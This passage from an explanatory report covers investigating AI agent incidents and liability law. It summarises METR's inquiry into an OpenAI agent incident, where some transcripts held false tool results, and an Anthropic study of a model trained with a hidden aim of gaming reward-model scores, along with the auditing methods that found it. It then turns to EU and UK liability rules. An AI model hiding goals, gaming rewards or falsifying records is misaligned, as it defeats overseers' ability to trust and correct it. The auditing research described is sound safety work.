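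METR does not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12. It also could not test what the main research model would have done with a different prompt or without the message board, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, including most quotations from reasoning traces beyond a limit of 30. METR says that it lost nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called instead for the access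 and editorial independence that the NTSB has. The comparison is fair, since the NTSB had 20 months for the Tempe investigation and did not need Uber to approve the wording of its report.

### Finding an aim that someone has hidden

An investigator may also want to know whether a model has an aim that does not show in ordinary use. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem at Anthropic by deliberately training a model to have such an aim. The model learned to seek high scores from the programs that rate answers during training, even when this made its answers worse for users. Part of the training used invented documents claiming that these programs give higher scores to answers with certain features, such as chocolate in recipes.

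Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing its aim. The three teams that could examine its parameters and training data all found the aim. They searched the training data, looked for prompts that provoked strange behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activations into patterns that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the aim.

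Only the fourth team had restricted access, so the result is suggestive at best. That team lacked both the parameters and the training data, so nobody can tell which mattered more. The training data also contained documents describing the preferences the model had learned to satisfy, and a harmful aim that developed by accident might leave no such obvious clue.

Later audits had mixed results. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that investigated the same model and found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the auditing agent did best with tools that generated varied prompts and analysed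 the answers. How hard the behaviour was to find also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted it.

These results do not support a rule that auditors always need to see inside a model. They do suggest that a failed search through prompts alone is poor evidence that nothing is hidden. The access auditors need depends on the claim they have to check:

- To establish what happened, they need complete transcripts and logs from the systems the agent acted on.
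- To test why the agent took a particular step, they also need to run the exact model from a saved point, with the original prompts and tools.
- To look for a hidden aim or the origin of a behaviour, they need the training data and history, and preferably the parameters.

METR had most of the first kind of access but could not run the main model or examine its training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants a fuller inquiry into whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR expects this could take weeks or months.

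### Recording safety decisions as they happen

Investigators would have less to reconstruct if a system recorded its safety decisions separately from its other text. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) proposes this for small language models that an organisation runs on its own computers. The system makes four decisions about each request: whether to accept it, how to handle it, whether a document collection contains enough evidence to support an answer, and whether to release the answer.

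Each decision leaves an entry in a record called a decision trace. The entry contains the type of decision, the rule or threshold behind it, the evidence consulted, the outcome, the time and a request identifier. In one example, the system blocks a request for bomb-making instructions, and the entry records the rule that blocked it. In another, the system answers a question about the capital of France, and the entry shows that the request passed the checks. Recording approvals matters because investigators usually want to know why a safeguard let something through.

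The software around the model records whether a named rule blocked a request, so this record, unlike a reasoning trace, does not depend on the model's account of itself. However, some of the checks are themselves language models, and recording their verdicts does not explain them.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 600 scenarios, and it handled 498 (83%) as intended. It did best on questions likely to produce invented facts (102 of 105) and worst at judging whether an answer was safe to release (84 of 120). The researchers say the traces help locate where each of the 102 failures first became visible, but they do not report how often or how quickly anyone could do this. They also did not test whether human auditors could use the records.

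Another of their experiments shows why a log should include effects as well as decisions. They let the system record its decision to reject a request but removed the connection that enforced it. The system then stopped 54% of harmful requests, down from 81.5%. An auditor who counted only the recorded rejections would have missed this drop.

The tests covered single questions and answers, with no memory, tools or other agents. To use the design for the hospital agent, developers would have to add a decision before each tool call, such as whether the agent may order contrast dye without a recent kidney test. They would also have to link decisions across steps, since actions that are acceptable individually can cause harm together.

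### Compared with aircraft and cars

The table compares the records in the Hugging Face case with what EASA proposes for aircraft and what UN Regulation No. 157 requires for automated driving.

| | Aircraft and cars | Agents in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Content | EASA: inputs, outputs and interactions with the user; UN rule: a short list of events | Actions, messages and reasoning, in far more detail than the UN rule requires |
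| Timing | EASA: accurate sequence; UN rule: within one second | Estimated times for individual actions |
| Integrity | EASA: preferably a separate, dedicated recorder | False tool results in about 7% of transcripts |
| Completeness | EASA: the data needed to reconstruct the event | Slightly over 90% of activity on the main message board |
| Access | EASA: data for official safety investigators | Voluntary, with a scope and redactions set by the company |

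The agents' records do not meet the standard EASA proposes for aircraft. Their content goes beyond what the UN rule requires a car to record, because an investigator can read what an agent wrote before it acted. But the agents could alter some of the results that appeared in their records, and a car's driving software is not supposed to be able to alter its recorder. OpenAI was running an experiment and had not designed the transcripts as accident records, so the comparison is more useful for identifying what a safety-critical agent would need than for judging whether OpenAI broke a rule.

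SAFESHIELD's decision traces have a clearer structure, but nobody has tested them on an agent or in an accident investigation. The AI Act's logging duties may not fill this gap either, because they do not list the data to record.

For the hospital agent, the most reliable record of the order would come from the hospital's ordering system, which should record each request in a log the agent cannot access. An investigator could compare that log with the agent's transcript and treat any disagreement as a reason to examine both. After an incident, the hospital should also keep a secure copy of the exact model and its settings for investigators to run, even if it has rightly stopped a dangerous agent from treating patients.

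## From explanation to legal responsibility

A hospital that has kept its agent's logs and a copy of the model still has to decide who may use them. After a serious accident, safety investigators, courts and regulators all ask for this evidence. Investigators use it to prevent future accidents and, under their rules, do not assign blame. Courts and regulators use it to decide who broke a rule and who has to pay.

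### Investigators who do not assign blame

The International Civil Aviation Organization sets the rules for investigating aircraft accidents in Annex 13 to its founding convention. The sole objective of these investigations is to prevent accidents, and they do not apportion blame or liability. EU Regulation 996/2010 adopts the same principle and provides that even a safety recommendation addressed to a company creates no presumption that the company was at fault.

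Suppose an NTSB investigator asks the remote agent in Michigan why the reply about the school bus was "No". The most useful answer might be that agents feel pressed to clear each request within seconds and rarely open a second camera view. An agent who expects that answer to be read out in court will probably say less.

Annex 13 and the EU regulation therefore restrict the use of witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and investigators' notes. A court or other competent authority can still release this material if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to the current or future investigations. In the United States, Congress barred the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages, although lawyers may use the factual reports of NTSB investigators.

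If one record serves both purposes, people become guarded about what they write in it. In the hypothetical dusk crash, an engineer who writes "we had too few images from dusk" helps the investigators but also gives the injured woman's lawyer an admission. If the records are kept completely separate, the court has to repeat the technical work, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

Whether investigators share evidence with courts should depend on the kind of evidence. The log, the sensor data and the installed model existed before investigators questioned anyone, so investigators and courts can each have an identical copy. Investigators should normally withhold from courts the statements and opinions that people gave them. Courts can question the same people under rules that let them refuse to incriminate themselves.

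### What an injured person has to prove in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless. It counts software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation, which covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data.

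The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original text covered products only after December 9, and the old directive covered those sold before December 9, so neither directive would have covered a product first sold on that day. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. An earlier version is not defective just because a better one exists. Uber's finding that its newer software would have braked for Elaine Herzberg would therefore not be enough under these rules to show that the old software was defective.

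The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Article 9 helps her to get the evidence. Once she has brought a case and shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who attends a hearing. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a manufacturer could not simply hand over unlabelled data. According to the Directive's recitals, its explanatory introduction, a company may also have to compile new documents from what it holds.

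Article 10 then allows the court to presume some facts, which the manufacturer can try to disprove.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
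| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The last row matters most for learned models. The recitals name machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes her case hard to prove. In the dusk crash, nobody could trace the detector's score of 0.46 back to the training images. Under this rule, that gap could count against the manufacturer instead of ending the woman's claim.

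### A crash with a missing log

Suppose the dusk crash happens in Germany in 2028, involving a car first sold there in 2027. The woman survives and sues the manufacturer. A traffic camera shows her crossing in plain view for three seconds while the car keeps its speed. This makes her claim plausible, so the court orders the manufacturer to disclose the log. But the log is missing, and what happens next depends on why.

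If the law required the car to have a recorder and it never had one, the recitals point to a presumption that the car was defective. They expressly include missing logging equipment among the breaches that should lead to this presumption, even though the manufacturer might object that a recorder doesn't protect anyone from being hit.

If the manufacturer has the log and withholds it, the court also presumes a defect. A company that searched for the log as badly as Tesla searched for its crash snapshot would risk this presumption even if it did not intend to hide anything.

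Article 9 may not cover a log that the manufacturer has deleted, because it applies to evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The woman could argue instead that the loss of the log makes proof excessively difficult and that the video shows a defect is likely.

She also has to connect the defect to her injuries. The missing recorder did not cause the collision, and being hit by a car is not a typical result of that defect alone. Her lawyer would need to argue that the likely defect was a failure to detect or brake for pedestrians, then ask the court to presume the causal link because the manufacturer's own records cannot establish it or rule it out. No court has yet decided how far one missing log can support a claim of this kind.

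The manufacturer can still win by rebutting the presumptions. Suppose the video had instead shown her stepping out from behind a van when the car was 8 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Even if it braked at once at 7 m/s², it would have needed

13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 13.8 metres

to stop. The manufacturer could argue that no car could have stopped in time, and the woman could reply that it should have been going more slowly beside parked vehicles. A full log might show that the software had allowed for the van, but a manufacturer without one can't prove it.

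This gives manufacturers a reason to keep logs much longer than the AI Act's minimum of six months. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

### Uneven national laws

A directive works through national legislation, and many countries were late in passing it. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that three of the 27 member states had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no publicly known progress.

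Germany published its law on October 27. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on December 4. Ireland had published no draft by then, although the responsible department had indicated that it would meet the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

A person injured in a country that hasn't yet passed a law to implement the Directive generally can't rely on the Directive directly against a private company. National courts still have to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

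The finished laws may also differ. Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to obtain. Reed Smith points out that the Directive does not expressly allow countries to vary that threshold, so the courts may have to decide whether the wording is valid.

### Incident reports and reasons under the AI Act

Compensation rules apply after someone sues, but Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to a national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health and serious damage to property. The provider has to report once it establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline ranges from 2 to 15 days depending on the incident (Jones Walker, 2025), and is 10 days for a death. A provider can send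 an incomplete report first and add to it later.

The provider must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This rule would stop a company from updating a faulty model and then giving investigators only the new version.

Article 73 does not cover the crashes discussed here, because the Act largely leaves cars and aircraft to their own sectors' laws. The same is true of trains, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). For medical devices, the article covers only breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, because manufacturers already report injuries under medical device law. The European Commission had expected reporting to begin in August 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems have been delayed, so few incidents are likely to qualify before the end of 2027.

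Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty under Article 55. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

Article 86 gives some people the right to have an organisation explain the main elements of a decision that affects them and the AI system's role in it. The right applies when the organisation bases the decision on a high-risk system whose use is listed in the Act, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights.

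Suppose an ambulance service uses software to rank emergency calls, and an ambulance reaches a man with a heart attack too late. The service might explain that the software ranked his call low because the caller said the man was talking normally, and that the dispatcher accepted the ranking. The man would learn where the decision went wrong, but not why the model gave so much weight to his talking. The software's developer may know, but Article 86 does not require the developer to tell him.

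The right also excludes systems that manage critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, and does not cover AI in medical devices or cars unless that use is also on the list. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, as data protection law does for some fully automated decisions. In a 2025 case about a woman refused a mobile phone contract over her credit score, the EU's Court of Justice held that providing a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result, which is the kind of counterfactual investigators use.

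### The UK's answer for automated cars

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company has to take responsibility for how a car drives before the government authorises the car to drive itself. The Act calls this company the authorised self-driving entity. Under the Act's safety principles, authorised cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

The "user-in-charge" is someone who sits in the car and could take over. While the car drives itself, this person generally can't be guilty of an offence arising from how it drives, such as speeding, but they remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance. If nobody in the car has this role, a licensed operator takes on duties such as overseeing the journey. In a case like the one in Austin, a regulator could therefore start by questioning the company about its remote agents, instead of the person who replied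 "No".

The user's protection ends if the car issues a takeover request and they do not take control within the time allowed. Whether a person or a company is responsible for a crash could therefore depend on the few seconds around a handover. A recorder accurate only to the nearest second, as UN Regulation No. 157 permits, might not be precise enough to settle this.

The Act also provides for inspectors who study incidents to reduce future risks and have no role in establishing blame or liability. The inspectors can demand information, and companies commit an offence if they withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information. The penalties are heavier if this leads to a death or serious injury. Cruise's incomplete crash report shows why a regulator would want such an offence.

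Under a 2018 Act, injured people normally claim from the car's insurer first, and the insurer can then claim from whoever caused the accident. In 2025 the government announced that it aimed to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Separately, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products in UK liability law. Its consultation runs until January 14, 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

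### Many hands

The UK approach addresses what the political scientist Dennis Thompson in 1980 called the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. In the dusk crash, the author of the data requirement, the engineers who raised the threshold and the safety director could each say that the crash would not have happened without the others.

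Bovens describes several ways to deal with this. A forum can hold the organisation as a whole to account, hold its leader to account for everyone, treat every member as equally responsible, or judge each person on their own contribution. The last is the fairest, but it needs the most evidence. A court can use a trace like the one in the dusk example to tell a careless requirement from a reasonable one that someone else misapplied.

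The Product Liability Directive spares the injured person most of this work. If a carmaker and the maker of a defective camera program are both liable, she can claim the full amount from either. Suppose she receives €400,000 from the carmaker, and a court later finds that the program accounted for 40% of the harm. The carmaker could try to recover €160,000 from its supplier, unless the supplier was a small company and the carmaker had agreed by contract to waive that right.

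The manufacturer also does not pay less when a third party contributed to the harm, such as an inattentive driver who hit somebody else. Under this rule, the Florida jury's finding that Tesla was 33% responsible would not have reduced what the victims could recover from the company.

Companies can also divide responsibility before anything goes wrong. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a code under which developers of general-purpose AI assign four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that this management works. A named risk owner can't later claim to have assumed that somebody else was watching the risk, but naming an owner achieves little if that person lacks the authority to delay a release.

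### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a technical system's failure that they had little power to prevent, which protects the system's reputation and the people who designed it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested to the operators that it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve. An account that begins with the operators' wrong decisions makes them look incompetent, but including the light raises questions about the panel's designers.

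Elish's term only partly fits the Tempe operator, who pleaded guilty while Uber faced no criminal charges. She could have prevented the crash by watching the road, so she had more control than the term implies. Still, nobody had to answer in court for the decisions that made her the last safeguard.

A selective decision chain can produce this result even if every statement in it is true. In the following invented example, a hospital system warns nurses when a patient may be about to stop breathing. The manufacturer's short account includes only the last three entries.

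| When | What happened | In the short account? |
|---|---|---|
| March | The manufacturer makes the alarm more sensitive, and false alarms double | No |
| May | The hospital raises the number of patients per nurse from four to six | No |
| 11:00 p.m. to 3:10 a.m. | The nurse answers 46 alarms, of which 45 are false | No |
| 3:10 a.m. | The system sounds an alarm without showing which reading caused it | Yes, but only that it sounded |
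| 3:11 a.m. | The nurse dismisses the alarm | Yes |
| 3:22 a.m. | The patient stops breathing | Yes |

Someone who reads only the short account would conclude that the nurse ignored a warning. The full record shows that she had faced an alarm about every five and a half minutes, almost all of them false, and that decisions by two organisations had increased the burden. She may still have made a mistake, for instance if a glance at the patient would have shown that this alarm was real. But a hospital that only disciplined her would leave the next nurse with the same alarms.

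An auditor can guard against selective accounts by asking who chose the first entry and what came before it. The chain should also show whether the person had the authority to act differently. In this example, the hospital's staffing rota would reveal the change in May that the manufacturer left out.

The Product Liability Directive gives the patient some protection if the manufacturer blames the nurse. In the Council of the EU's text of the recitals, the use a manufacturer must expect includes a user's foreseeable lack of concentration, and warnings alone do not make a defective product safe. If the alarm system was defective, the nurse's mistake would not reduce what its manufacturer owed the patient. She could still lose her job or be prosecuted, because the Directive covers only compensation.

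### When a supplier holds the evidence

The party with the legal duty often lacks the evidence it needs to fulfil that duty. Ana Jankov and Piernot explain in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies connecting their software to an outside AI service often log the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved or the thresholds it applied. The supplier may also update or replace the model, so a device maker sued over a recommendation made in the spring might find in the autumn that the model behind it no longer exists.

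Records of training data can be even harder to obtain, because the supplier may never have made them. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documenting their data as slow and optional, and that poor labelling is a particular problem in datasets from outside vendors.

The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) describes how Germany extended its disclosure rules to third parties. A German court can order a software supplier, or an authority that monitors product safety, to disclose evidence in a case between other parties. A supplier that is not a party to the case can refuse to reveal its trade secrets. Its failure to disclose evidence creates no presumption that the product was defective, although the court may be able to impose penalties.

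Germany also introduced a procedure in which an independent expert assesses whether material such as source code or training data needs to stay secret. At first, only the opposing side's lawyers can see the material. This could make courts more willing to order disclosure, since they would not have to choose between exposing a model to competitors and deciding the case without the evidence.

Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This would help a device maker obtain a supplier's test results, but the EU has postponed this rule along with others, and an injured patient is not a party to the contract.

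Lawyers are advising companies to negotiate such terms now. Reed Smith recommends contracts that assign responsibility for safety updates and provide access to the information needed to defend a claim. Matheson suggests establishing who can change each safety-critical part of the software, who reviews its performance and who decides on remedies. For a learned model, the contract should also require the supplier to record which version produced each output, give notice before replacing a version, and keep a copy of it that an independent expert can run. The supplier should keep these records and copies for ten years, the period in which people can normally bring claims. A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large AI developer, which is a reason to set minimum terms by law.

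Better access also exposes the company to more disclosure. If a device maker has a contractual right to its supplier's logs, a court may decide that the logs are at the device maker's disposal and presume a defect if it does not produce them. Some companies might prefer not to have that right, but they would be taking a risk. A patient can still obtain the presumption by showing that proof is excessively difficult and a defect is likely, and the supplier would hold the logs that might rebut it.
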